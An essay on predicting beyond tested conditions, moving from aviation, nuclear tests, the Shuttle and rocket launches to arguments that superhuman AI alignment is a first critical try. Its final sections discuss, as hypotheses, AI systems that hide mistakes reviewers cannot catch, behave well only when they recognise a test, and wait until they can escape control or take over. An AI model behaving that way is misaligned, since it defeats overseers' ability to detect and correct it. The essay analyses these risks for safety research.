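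Bell's designers relied as far as they could on what already worked. They modelled the fuselage on a .50-calibre bullet, which, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes, was known not to tumble at supersonic speeds. They also made the wings very thin and unswept. According to a Virginia Tech case study (2001), the advantages of sweep were known in theory, but it would have added risk to an already complicated design.

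The X-1's designers left a large margin where they had no basis for an estimate. They designed the structure to withstand 18 times the force of gravity, compared with 12 for fighters of the day, according to ETHW's *The X-1 Project*. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Supersonic Research Airplane XS-1 Report No. 1* (1948), two of Bell's managers admit that this figure was "based principally upon ignorance". The designers expected the wing to disturb the air around the tail, so they placed the horizontal tail high and let the pilot tilt the whole surface as well as the elevator, the hinged flap at its rear edge.

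A B-29 bomber carried the X-1 up and dropped it. The pilot could then go faster in level flight or a climb, and could shut off the rocket at once if anything went wrong. Testing at high altitude also reduced the forces on the aeroplane at a given Mach number. After ten glides in Florida and a few more in California, a Bell pilot made the first powered flight in December 1946. The Air Force took over in August 1947 with Chuck Yeager as its pilot, and he and the engineers used the results of each flight to decide how much faster to go next.

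| Mach number | What the pilot found |
|---|---|
| 0.795 (December 1946) | Satisfactory handling on the first powered flight |
| 0.87 | Light shaking, and the right wing felt heavy |
| 0.92 | Severe shaking; the nose, which had tended to drop, now tended to rise |
| 0.94 to 0.96 | Elevator and rudder lost nearly all their effect; shaking stopped |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | Elevator and rudder worked again |
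| 1.06 (14 October 1947) | First supersonic flight |
| 1.35 (6 November 1947) | Controls heavier, handling otherwise normal |

The loss of the elevator might have ended the programme or killed Yeager. Before flying beyond Mach 0.92, the team had paused to install a faster motor for tilting the tail, because model tests suggested that the original might be too slow. On 14 October Yeager first tried the tilting tail at Mach 0.84, 0.88 and 0.95. It still worked, so he let the speed rise.

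Model tests had predicted the general pattern of nose-up and nose-down tendencies up to about Mach 0.94. Above that speed, the aeroplane went through further changes that nobody had expected, including the largest of all near Mach 1. The team relied mostly on its margins and caution to handle them.

Yeager had extended the tested range in Mach number, but only in thin air. Just above Mach 1 at 49,000 feet, he had to apply 25.5 pounds of force to the elevator control. According to the U.S. Air Force report, the same manoeuvre in the dense air at sea level would take about 223 pounds. An ordinary fighter's larger elevator would make that force about four times as great.

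### The slotted tunnel and the area rule

Engineers made wind tunnels usable near Mach 1 only after Yeager's flight. Solid walls squeeze the air past a model and make it go too fast, whereas a stream with no walls spreads out and goes too slowly. Ray Wright, a physicist at the NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, calculated that walls with lengthwise slots could make the two errors cancel. Wright and Ward report in *NACA Transonic Wind-Tunnel Test Sections* that experiments confirmed his calculation and that the tunnel did not choke.

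Wright's theory covered only subsonic flow. According to Corneliussen's *The Transonic Wind Tunnel and the NACA Technical Culture*, the operators apparently discovered by luck that the slotted tunnel also ran smoothly at low supersonic speeds if they simply increased the power. By 1950 Langley had fitted slots to a tunnel eight feet across.

Aircraft companies needed a way to reduce drag near Mach 1. The X-1 had shown only that a rocket could push an aeroplane past that speed, and models of new military jets met more drag near it than their engines could overcome. Richard Whitcomb, a young engineer at Langley, tested combinations of swept wing and fuselage in 1949 and 1950. Wallace, in *The Whitcomb Area Rule*, reports that none of them reduced drag much close to Mach 1. The argument for sweep is about a wing on its own, but Whitcomb's models also had fuselages.

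In late 1951 he used the slotted tunnel to photograph the flow and found larger shock waves than anyone had expected. Some weeks later Busemann, who had moved to Langley after the war, compared air near the speed of sound to a bundle of pipes of fixed width in a talk. A slow stream of air can get past a bulge by becoming narrower and faster, but near Mach 1 a change in speed hardly alters the width of the stream, again because 1 − *M*² is close to zero. The bulge therefore pushes the air outwards, and that air pushes out the air beyond it, so the disturbance spreads a long way.

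Whitcomb realised that the drag must depend on the total cross-section of the wings, fuselage and tail at each point along the aeroplane's length. Engineers call this the *area rule*. The total should rise and fall smoothly from nose to tail. If a fuselage has a cross-section of three square metres and the wings add 0.8 at some point, the designer can narrow the fuselage there to 2.2, which gives it a waist like a Coke bottle's. In tests in early 1952, narrowing the body removed about 60% of the extra drag that straight and triangular wings caused near the speed of sound.

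Convair, an aircraft manufacturer, had already begun to build the F-102, a jet that was supposed to be supersonic. A model had shown too much drag in the wind tunnel in 1952, but Convair went ahead, and in January 1954 the aircraft could not exceed Mach 1 in level flight. The Air Force threatened to cancel the contract. Convair then built a version with a narrowed fuselage, the F-102A, in 117 working days. In December 1954 it flew faster than sound during its initial climb, and Wallace puts the gain in speed at about 25%. That figure probably overstates the effect of the area rule, because the F-102A also had a more powerful engine. The tunnel tests are better evidence because Whitcomb could change the shape of the body while keeping everything else the same.

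Wallace says that no available theory explained the drag Whitcomb was studying. She adds that, in retrospect, the area rule was implicit in the mathematics of Wallace Hayes's 1947 doctoral thesis on supersonic flow. If so, the theory existed before the experiments, but nobody had drawn the practical conclusion from it.

### How much did theory contribute?

The X-1 is a difficult case for the strong claim that going far beyond the tested range requires theory. Its designers had no usable theory for speeds around Mach 1, yet Yeager flew it safely through them on his ninth powered flight. A defender of the claim could reply that he did not go very far beyond what engineers knew. Wind tunnels were reliable below about Mach 0.8 and above 1.2, and bullets had supplied measurements of supersonic drag, so for drag, at least, the team was filling a gap between two tested ranges. Nobody had comparable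 experience of controlling an aeroplane at those speeds, and most of the surprises involved control.

Small steps worked for the X-1 because shaking gave the team a warning well before Yeager lost elevator control, he could slow down within seconds, and the engineers had time to study each flight before the next. P-38 pilots reached some of the same speeds without those advantages, and several lost control. Proposals to advance AI in small steps would also have to meet these conditions.

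The history better supports the middle version of the claim, that theory makes a step safer and cheaper. At full thrust the X-1 used up its fuel in under three minutes, too soon to be useful to an air force. Practical supersonic aircraft needed much lower drag. Swept wings and Wright's slots came from theory, while Whitcomb found the area rule by combining photographs from the tunnel with Busemann's informal picture of the flow. None of these advances required a solution to the full equations. Grumman, another manufacturer, learned of the area rule while it was still designing its F9F-9 Tiger, and in August 1954 the Tiger passed Mach 1 in level flight without using its afterburner.

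## When the first use is the real test: how well predictions held

Yeager could approach the speed of sound in small steps and slow down if something went wrong. Some systems don't allow this. Nobody can stop a nuclear explosion partway through to study the results, and a spacecraft that has begun to fall out of orbit has to finish the descent. A *first critical try* is the first use of a system in conditions where a failure could not be undone. Before it, people have only their calculations and whatever tests they can run under milder conditions.

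### Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, physicists working on the first atomic bombs asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Edward Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who concluded that this could not happen. Further calculations by Teller and Hans Bethe appeared to confirm his conclusion, and the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, went ahead in July 1945. In 1946, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument and extended it to much larger bombs.

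The calculation compared how fast very hot air would gain energy from fusing nitrogen with how fast it would lose energy as radiation from its fast electrons escaped through the surrounding air. Like a fire, the reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. If the loss is larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger:

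- They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. This gave each nucleus a target area of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). For neutrons hitting nitrogen, measurements had shown peaks of only about an eighth of a barn.
- They assumed that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), although some of the likely reactions release less.
- They assumed that all of this energy would stay in the air nearby.

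Even so, the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But at a temperature of about 10 MeV, or over 100 billion degrees, the losses were less than three times the gains.

But no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, because the particles from the reactions would escape from a smaller region before heating it. A sphere of air that size contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and at a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV. Their total energy is 6 × 10³² MeV, or about 23,000 megatons of TNT, without counting the electrons. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded 50 megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*.

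As predicted, the Trinity test did not set the atmosphere on fire. James Conant, a senior administrator of wartime science who witnessed the test, briefly thought it had, because the flash lasted longer than he expected. The historian Alex Wellerstein quotes him on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

The sky did not burn, so the physicists' answer was right, but their reasoning could still have been wrong. The way they argued is better evidence that it was sound. They calculated an upper limit instead of trying to calculate how much nitrogen would fuse, and a limit can be correct even if most of the numbers behind it are poor. They had already assumed that every collision causes a reaction, so learning that nitrogen reacts more readily than anyone thought would have made little difference. Even so, they wrote that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment, and they recommended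 more work.

### Castle Bravo

Eight years later, physicists at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, did overlook a reaction. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) gives 6 megatons as the highest yield anyone had predicted.

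This was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with "dry" fuel, lithium deuteride. It is a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Neutrons in the explosion split lithium-6, the lighter kind of lithium, into helium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses very easily with deuterium. Only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. The designers had expected the rest, lithium-7, to add little.

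According to The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build*, the neutrons also turned lithium-7 into tritium and helium. This happens only if the neutron has more than about 2.8 MeV of energy, and the fusion of deuterium with tritium produces neutrons of about 14 MeV. As is usual with omitted effects, the reaction was absent at low energies but decisive at high ones. The designers could have discovered it by exposing a small sample of lithium to fast neutrons, without a test explosion.

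Distance was the main protection against a wrong prediction, and it worked much better against the blast than against fallout. Under the similarity rule for blast waves, the distance at which a given pressure occurs grows with the cube root of the energy. A yield 2.5 times the prediction therefore multiplies the danger distance by 2.5^(1/3), or 1.36. Anyone stationed at 1.5 times the calculated danger distance would still have been safe from the blast.

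No such forgiving rule applies to fallout. A bigger explosion can produce more radioactive material and lift it higher, and where it lands depends on the wind. Forecasters had expected high-altitude winds to carry the fallout away, but it spread over 7,000 square miles and exposed islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation. Los Alamos says the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

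### The first Space Shuttle flight

NASA put a crew aboard the Space Shuttle on its first flight into orbit, in April 1981. The Shuttle's orbiter, the part that returns to Earth, enters the upper atmosphere at about Mach 25 and glides to a landing in half an hour. Its designers could not raise the speed a little on each flight, as the X-1 team had done, because every return from orbit starts at full speed. They relied on theory and on model tests, which took about 46,000 hours in wind tunnels and used 101 models over the whole Shuttle programme.

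During the fastest part of the descent, the orbiter flies with its nose about 40 degrees above the direction of travel. A hinged panel under the engines, the body flap, helps hold it at that angle. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995) lists a flap angle of 15.97 degrees at Mach 23.7 and 73 kilometres. Engineers had thought half that, or about 8 degrees, would be necessary.

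This happened because air flowing around the orbiter becomes so hot that its molecules break apart, which absorbs energy. This lowers the *ratio of specific heats*, which determines how a gas's pressure changes as it expands. In Brauckmann and colleagues' computer calculations, the ratio fell from its usual 1.4 to about 1.14 near the orbiter's underside. The pressure therefore dropped further than expected as the air expanded around the rear fifth of the vehicle. With less pressure under the tail, the nose tended to rise, and the flap had to go further down to compensate.

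The error in the pressures was small, equivalent to moving the centre of the air's upward push forward by roughly 30 centimetres on a vehicle 33 metres long. But the flap only balances the small difference between large forces, so a shift of about 1% doubled its angle.

The wind tunnels had missed this because their air was too cool. In the Mach 10 tunnel that Brauckmann and colleagues used for their later tests, the air starts at 1,350 °F (732 °C) and carries about 1 million joules of energy per kilogram. In flight, the air at that moment carried about 24 million. Matching the speed alone would not have helped. A helium tunnel came close to the flight's Mach and Reynolds numbers, but helium has a ratio of specific heats of 1.67, and the results were wrong in the opposite direction. The best match came from a tunnel at only Mach 6 filled with carbon tetrafluoride, a heavy gas whose ratio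 was about 1.15 in the hot layer around the model. Using this gas changed the tendency to pitch up nearly as much as the flight had. Two NASA researchers had described this use of the gas in 1969, twelve years before the flight.

Engineers knew about the missing ratio and had a way to imitate it. Before the flight they considered the effects of hot air, but they thought the data were too uncertain to justify changing their best estimate, so they widened the allowance for error instead.

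Gamble, Cooke and colleagues describe in *The Development and Application of Aerodynamic Uncertainties* how NASA chose those allowances. One set, the *tolerances*, came from how much results varied when engineers repeated tests with different models and tunnels. A larger set, the *variations*, came from the differences between wind-tunnel predictions and flight measurements for earlier aircraft of similar shape. Repeated tests can't reveal an error that all the tunnels share, such as the one caused by their cool air. The differences between prediction and flight include shared errors, although the earlier aircraft had not flown under the same conditions. There were also few flight records, and a team of specialists had to agree on the final numbers partly by judgement.

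Engineers then tested the control system with several predictions wrong at once. Nine numbers described how the orbiter would roll, yaw and slip sideways, so the engineers could not check every combination of errors. They picked 26 combinations that looked dangerous and had pilots fly almost 600 simulated descents with them. Several runs ended in trouble, and NASA changed the control system. At high speeds, for instance, it now started turns with small thrusters instead of the hinged surfaces on the wings.

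A late discovery shows how much the allowances were needed. In January 1980 researchers at NASA's Langley centre found that the orbiter's sideways stability near Mach 6 was very different from the official prediction. Earlier tests had measured it at sideslip angles of one or two degrees, but the behaviour could change within half a degree. NASA altered the path of the first flight so that the orbiter would not reverse a turn near that speed.

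The flap error did not endanger the crew because the flap could move to about 22.5 degrees and the control system did not rely on the prediction to move it. The system moved the flap automatically until the wing's control surfaces returned to their planned position, so it corrected for the error before anybody knew the cause. Another prediction failed during the first turn, when the orbiter swung from side to side much more than expected, mainly because engineers had misjudged how the thrusters would make it roll. Wallace, Austin and colleagues, engineers at NASA and the contractor Rockwell, report that measurements from the first flight did not verify the predictions of the Shuttle's aerodynamics and performance.

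*Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994), by Weilmuenster, Gnoffo and Greene, included the chemistry of hot air and reproduced the flap angles to within 10%. This supports the explanation well, but matching a result after the flight is easier than predicting it.

### Validation domain and application domain

Engineers who rely on computer models have a standard set of questions for this problem. William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, did much to develop them in the early 2000s. Oberkampf and Trucano separate *verification*, checking that the computer solves the chosen equations correctly, from *validation*, comparing the results with measurements to see whether the equations describe reality well enough. Calculating Castle Bravo's yield more precisely would have been verification,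 and it would not have revealed the lithium-7 reaction, because the equations left that reaction out.

The *validation domain*, or tested range, is the set of conditions in which people have compared the model with measurements. The *application domain* is the set of conditions in which they intend to rely on it. If the application domain lies entirely inside the validation domain, engineers can estimate the likely error from past comparisons. If the two only partly overlap, some predictions are extrapolations. If they don't overlap at all, the accuracy of the prediction depends entirely on whether the model contains the right causes, which measurements from the validation domain can't establish.

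Whether the tested conditions overlap with those of first use depends on which quantities people compare, and leaving out one that affects the result can hide a gap. The Shuttle's engineers compared tunnel and flight conditions by Mach number, by Reynolds number and, above Mach 15, by a combination of the two that describes the layer of slow air near the surface. By those measures, the tests covered much of the descent. If the engineers had also compared the ratio of specific heats, they would have seen a gap. Similarly, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was within the tested range in span but not in the shape and weight of its deck.

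Where the domains do not overlap, engineers compare the *margin* (the distance between the predicted value and the point of failure) with the *uncertainty* (how far wrong the prediction might be). For the body flap, the predicted angle was about 8 degrees and the limit about 22.5, which left a margin of about 14.5 degrees. The prediction error of 8 degrees used up a little over half of that margin.

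This calculation is simple in hindsight, but the uncertainty is hard to estimate beforehand, because predicting how wrong a model will be outside its validation domain is itself an extrapolation. The Shuttle team used the record of past errors, and the 1946 physicists used worst-case assumptions. Uncertainty estimates that include only the errors people have already thought of tend to be too small.

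### How often new rockets fail

These three cases are famous because something dramatic happened or might have happened, so we can't use them to estimate how often first uses go wrong. Rockets are better for this because engineers have understood the basic theory of rocket flight for about a century, many organisations have built new designs, and anyone can see whether a launch failed.

Seradata's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025), by a company that keeps a database of space launches, gives results for new rockets since 2010:

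| Flight of a new rocket | Failures | Flights | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 40 | 45% |
| Second | 7 | 26 | 27% |
| Third | 1 | 18 | 6% |
| Fourth | 2 | 13 | 15% |
| Fifth | 0 | 12 | 0% |

The count has two small flaws. The list has only 39 rockets, and it counts the first flight of Europe's Ariane 6 as a failure, although that rocket reached orbit before its upper stage malfunctioned. Neither flaw changes the first-flight rate by more than three percentage points.

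Later flights succeed more often partly because a company whose rocket fails may never launch another. But individual rockets also improved. Of the twelve on the list that reached a fifth flight, four had failed on their first and none failed on their fifth. Their builders found and fixed particular mistakes between those flights, without acquiring a new theory of rocketry.

Official estimates have also been too optimistic. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, engineers estimate how likely each known kind of failure is and combine the results. For example, if a rocket has 1,000 essential parts and each works 99.999% of the time, the whole rocket should succeed on 99% of its flights. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, a NASA study of launches from 1980 to 2017, reports that new rockets have failed significantly more often in early flights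 than such assessments predicted. A likely reason is that a list of parts leaves out mistakes in the design, the software and the way the parts work together.

Experience seems to help first flights succeed. An older count in The Space Review put their failure rate at 33% for experienced companies and 73% for newcomers. Both groups could read the same textbooks, so differences in theory are unlikely to explain the gap. Experienced companies have more money and often reuse parts that have already flown, but they also know many practical details that aren't in textbooks.

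A trend in these numbers can also mislead. Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable* (2013) reported that half of all brand-new rockets since 1990 had failed on their first flight. Only three of the ten launched from 2000 onwards had failed, so it suggested that new rockets were becoming more reliable. The 45% failure rate since 2010 shows no lasting improvement, although the later list includes many more start-ups.

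The 45% comes mostly from rockets that carried no people and whose builders could lose one and try again, so it should not be read as the chance that any first critical try will fail. Such a builder has less reason to pay for another year of ground testing. Isar Aerospace's Spectrum, the rocket that prompted Seradata's table, flew for about 30 seconds in March 2025 before its safety system shut down the engines and it fell into the sea. The company's chief executive called the flight "a great success". Still, the failures show that a mature theory is not enough to make a complicated machine work the first time, even at speeds and heights that other rockets have reached many times.

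### What the successful predictions had in common

The 1946 calculation and the Shuttle's descent both went well, but only the 1946 prediction was accurate. The Shuttle's engineers were wrong about the flap by a factor of two. In both cases, people had identified the weakest parts of their predictions beforehand and asked what would happen if those parts were badly wrong.

The allowances also applied to the quantity that determined safety. For the atmosphere, this was the balance between energy gained and energy lost, and for the orbiter it was the ability to stay under control. At Bikini, distance protected well against a larger blast, but the danger to the islanders came from fallout.

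According to Gamble and colleagues, NASA also made the first descent "as benign as possible", with no manoeuvres except the turns the orbiter needed to reach its landing site. Crews performed 25 test manoeuvres on the second flight, and NASA spread the rest of the programme over a planned 17 flights. NASA could therefore add the harder parts gradually, even though it could not divide the descent itself into small steps.

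Only the Shuttle could correct an error during the event itself. The physicists who considered whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere could not adjust anything once it had gone off, so they needed an upper limit that would hold however wrong their best guesses were. Castle Bravo's designers could not adjust anything during the test either, and a similar worst-case calculation would have been easy. They predicted about 6 megatons on the assumption that only lithium-6, which made up 40% of the fuel's lithium, could make tritium. Had they assumed that all of the lithium could, and that the yield would rise in proportion, they would have got 6/0.4, or 15 megatons. The exact match with the actual yield is luck, because a bomb's yield does not simply follow its supply of tritium, but even a crude estimate like this would have been a reason to clear a much larger area.

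## The argument that aligning superhuman AI is such an extrapolation

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to be a first critical try for everybody on Earth, because people would not get a second chance if it turned out to be misaligned. They conclude that nobody could have good reason to trust such a system beforehand without a theory of how it works. One can set the argument out as four premises:

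1. A method that worked inside the tested range gives no assurance outside it, unless there is reason to think that the same causes still govern the result.
2. Superhuman AI would differ from the systems that developers have tested in ways that matter for alignment.
3. Developers cannot approach superhuman AI through a series of failures that are all survivable.
4. Only theory can supply the missing reason.

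Together these give the strong version of the claim about theory, applied to alignment. They imply that without a theory, the developers of a superhuman AI would have no good grounds for ruling out misalignment, but not that the AI would be misaligned.

### Why good test results may not carry over

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two neural networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new data. They conclude that standard tests are not enough to assure the safety of widely used, generally intelligent systems.

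For example, imagine two AI systems that write software. One reports every mistake it makes. The other reports a mistake only if a human reviewer would find it anyway. As long as the reviewers can find every mistake, the two systems behave identically. Suppose a developer has one of them, doesn't know which, and starts out thinking that the honest kind is twice as likely. Bayes' rule shows how test results should change that judgement:

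odds after testing = odds before testing × (chance of these results from the honest kind / chance of these results from the other kind)

Both kinds of system would give the same test results, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1 however many tests the developer runs. The systems start to differ when they make mistakes that reviewers can't find, so the reviewers won't notice the difference.

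Past success is still some evidence, because it also matters how likely each rule was before testing, and training does not pick at random among all the rules that fit the data. It tends to favour simple ones, which may be part of why networks often do well on new examples of a familiar kind. But nobody can say exactly which rules training favours. Kosoy told Petillo that researchers don't have a mathematical description of the class of functions that networks succeed in learning. She added that more complicated concepts take more examples to learn, and that human values are very complicated. The first premise is therefore sound, but it only requires a reason and doesn't specify how good that reason has to be.

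### What would be different about superhuman AI

A superhuman AI would, by definition, be more capable than anything in the tested range. Its greater ability would probably come with other changes, at least four of which could affect alignment.

- The system could find plans that no person has thought of. Training may have discouraged the harmful plans that people recognised without discouraging unfamiliar ones.
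- It would see options that weaker systems don't have. An AI that has never had a realistic way to escape its developers' control has never shown what it would do with one.
- It might recognise a test. Good behaviour in tests is then evidence only about how the system behaves when it believes somebody is testing it.
- People might be unable to judge its outputs. If the people who rate its answers can't tell a good plan from one that merely looks good, training will reward plans that look good.

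Kosoy also distinguishes ability from alignment, a point she credits to Soares. She argues that enough trial and error will eventually produce capable agents, because ability helps with almost any task, but that nothing similar leads those agents towards human values. Her example is evolution, a crude process that produced the human brain. If she is right, a system's abilities could carry over to new conditions even if its alignment did not. However, evolution is only one case, and AI developers, unlike evolution, can choose what to reward and change it when they dislike the results.

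The four changes don't have to happen together. For example, a system could be better at mathematics than any human and still have no way to act outside a sealed computer, and a machine could check its proofs. The second premise is most convincing for a system that acts freely in the world on problems where people can't check the answers.

### Before and After

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives Yudkowsky and Soares's full case. They divide the future at the point where an AI, or a group of AIs, could kill everybody if it preferred to. Developers have to align the AI Before that point, while they can still correct it, and the alignment has to hold After it. They can run as many experiments as they like Before, but none of these will take place under the conditions in which the alignment has to hold.

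Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to choosing a dictator. Suppose someone is considering making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of their country, and first tests him as mock dictator of their town. The townspeople are watching, and they can still beat Bob up or refuse him the job. Abusing mock power there is very different from ordering an army to intimidate parliament, so Bob's good behaviour in the town is weak evidence about how he would run the country.

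Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence from a trial as mock dictator can be. Suppose 30% of candidates would abuse real power, half of those would also misbehave in the trial, and trustworthy candidates always pass. A candidate who passes then has an 18% chance of being an abuser, down from 30% before the trial. But if only one abuser in twenty is careless enough to fail, the chance after a pass is 29%, so the trial is almost useless. We learn less from a trial when candidates are better at recognising it.

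Yudkowsky and Soares consider some ways around the problem. With a good theory of cognition, developers could read the AI's internal states, predict which state it would enter if it really could take over, and build simulations meant to produce nearly the same state. But their only reason to think the two states matched would be the theory, which they would not have tested on that point. An AI's mind is also likely to change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, and any successors it builds may work differently inside. Developers can apply what they learn from minds Before to minds After only by relying on "an untested theory of how minds change".

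Developers could instead trick a weaker AI into believing it could take over, and train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this AI would be "dumb enough to be fooled". Being told about a weapon is also different from building one and understanding it in detail. Another proposal is to have several superintelligences police one another, but the first real test of that arrangement would also come After.

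Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the inference depends on an untested theory, but so does every extrapolation. Froude's theory of how resistance changes between a model and a ship was untested until the Admiralty towed the *Greyhound*, though a wrong prediction would have done him little harm. Developers can similarly test a theory of how AI minds change by predicting how each new model will differ from the last. They could answer that none of those tests gives an AI a real opportunity to take over. That limits what the tests can show, but a theory that had correctly predicted many earlier changes would still deserve more trust than one that had predicted none.

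Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on how misaligned systems behave Before. If such systems tend to misbehave early and clumsily, developers will get survivable failures to learn from, much as the shaking of the X-1 warned Yeager before he lost elevator control. The argument requires a misaligned system to behave well until it can succeed, or at least requires the early failures to have different causes from the later ones. It also requires a fairly abrupt change between Before and After, but critics reply that progress is gradual.

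### Newtonian mechanics and the limits of a good theory

Even an excellent theory might not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares's example is Newtonian mechanics, which made accurate predictions in many experiments but fails at speeds close to that of light. They imagine that, before anyone had discovered Newtonian mechanics, aliens promised Earth great wealth if it completed an interstellar delivery and threatened to destroy it if it failed. Scientists then discover the theory and ask for permission to launch. They have a great deal of evidence for it, and a regulator could point only to a few small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

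According to Newtonian mechanics, bringing a mass *m* to a speed *v* takes an energy of ½*mv*². Einstein's theory of relativity gives

(1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) − 1) *mc*²,

where *c* is the speed of light. The table compares the two.

| Speed | Energy needed, as a multiple of Newton's figure |
|---|---|
| 7.8 km/s (low Earth orbit) | 1.0000000005 |
| 10% of the speed of light | 1.008 |
| 50% | 1.24 |
| 90% | 3.2 |
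| 99% | 12.4 |

Somebody who used Newton's formula to plan a delivery at 99% of the speed of light would supply about 8% of the energy it needed. Engineers knew something was wrong with Glauert's formula for lift because it gave an infinite answer at the speed of sound. Newton's formula gives a reasonable-looking answer at every speed, so the planner would have no such warning.

Anomalies are also hard to interpret. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the 19th century, astronomers kept Newton's theory and found Neptune, whose pull explained the difference. Mercury's orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory predicts, and some of them expected to explain that with another undiscovered planet. A regulator who refused every launch while any anomaly remained might never approve one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a realistic regulator probably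 couldn't tell that it had to say no, which is partly why they have little hope for an international coalition and want people to leave the problem alone.

Relativity changed the concepts of physics as well as its formulas. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview on AI safety, Armstrong says that concepts such as inertial mass needed a Newtonian universe to make sense, and that the constant speed of light broke them. Alignment relies on concepts that could break too. "What the user wants" is reasonably clear when an AI is booking a flight, but much less so when it can change what the user wants, so the alignment researcher John Wentworth looks for definitions that would stay robust under such pressure. But Armstrong doesn't think there were many ways to reform the Newtonian concepts, so people may be able to find the right extension of a concept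 once they know what broke it.

If the comparison with Newton is fair, it weakens the case for relying on theory. Even a theory of AI as successful as Newton's, which would be an extraordinary achievement, might not cover the conditions After. The four premises make theory necessary for justified confidence but not sufficient.

### Soares on AI as a science

Soares used both Bob and Newton before the book, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He writes that AI used to be a science, because researchers were trying to develop a theory of cognition. They failed, and most developers now train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without trying to understand the resulting minds.

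One of Soares's three obstacles is timing. Researchers who try to align an AI by working out how it thinks will also see where its thinking is inefficient or interferes with itself. He expects them to find ways to make it more capable before they find ways to align it.

He also doubts that regulators could tell real solutions from fake ones. He complains that companies already use the word "alignment" for superficial results, such as a model that doesn't say bad words. He thinks GPT-4's answers to moral questions, which people took as a good sign, mostly show that the model can predict what people want to hear.

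In a real science, as Soares describes it, researchers could write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks can do now, and could identify strange failures by reasoning before anyone ran into them. Several teams that had shown these abilities would have competing models of how AI minds will work at larger scale. Regulators could then follow the scientists' consensus when deciding who may build something more capable. This standard is demanding, but outsiders could check whether researchers had met it.

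The remaining obstacle is the first critical try. Soares advises developers to give the AI the smallest task that would be enough, since Newtonian mechanics works fine for putting a satellite into orbit. The table supports this, because the error at that speed is half a part in a billion. But satellite navigation needs relativistic corrections, even though its satellites orbit higher and move more slowly. How far a theory has to extend therefore depends on what people want the system to do, as well as on how capable it is.

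Soares does not expect a theory to arrive in time. He would prefer that people stop developing more capable AI and look for another route to the future he hopes for, such as uploading (running human minds on computers). His fallback is to make AI a science again. The argument that alignment needs a theory can therefore lead people to work on one, as Kosoy does, or to call for a halt, as Soares does.

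A reader of the essay found it odd to say that AI became less scientific once researchers had actual machine intelligence to study. The reader pointed to the Wright brothers, who followed the published aerodynamics closely, found much of it wrong, and collected their own data. Their example is a good reply to the idea that theory has to come first. But the Wrights could measure lift, the quantity they cared about, and a bad glider could hurt only its pilot. Defenders of Soares answer that nobody understands language models as well as the Wrights understood flight.

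Another critic doubts that aligning a network takes the same knowledge as improving it. Improving it may require a detailed account of its internal calculations, but developers might be able to predict its overall behaviour from a much coarser theory, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. If so, alignment research would not always speed up more dangerous work. However, nobody has yet produced such a theory for the behaviour that matters.

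### Kosoy and Shah

Kosoy and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued online about whether alignment needs mathematical theory. Kosoy continued the discussion shortly afterwards in an essay, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics* (14 February 2020). She held that trial and error is too expensive for sending a spaceship to Mars or making a superintelligent AI, and wrote that "without theory you cannot extrapolate." Engineers can test a spaceship's parts on Earth, but she thought they need theory to know what they can safely infer from the tests.

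Shah answered that he extrapolates quite well to new programming problems without building a mathematical theory of how to write code, and usually without proving that his code is correct. Kosoy said that she had made a sandwich that morning without any theory either. Shah then asked why she hadn't needed a theory, since the ingredients were presumably arranged slightly differently from any she had seen before.

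He also thought that proofs about a complicated real environment tend to rest on unrealistic assumptions. He asked Kosoy to imagine an engineer who has never seen resonance destroy a bridge. The engineer considers wind and cars, assumes an upper limit on the forces, and proves that the bridge will stand. But the engineer never thought of resonance, so the limit is too low and the bridge falls. Kosoy replied that resonance follows from the equations of motion, whether or not the engineer has heard of it. A proof that the bridge is stable under realistic assumptions about the strength and rhythm of outside forces would therefore cover resonance.

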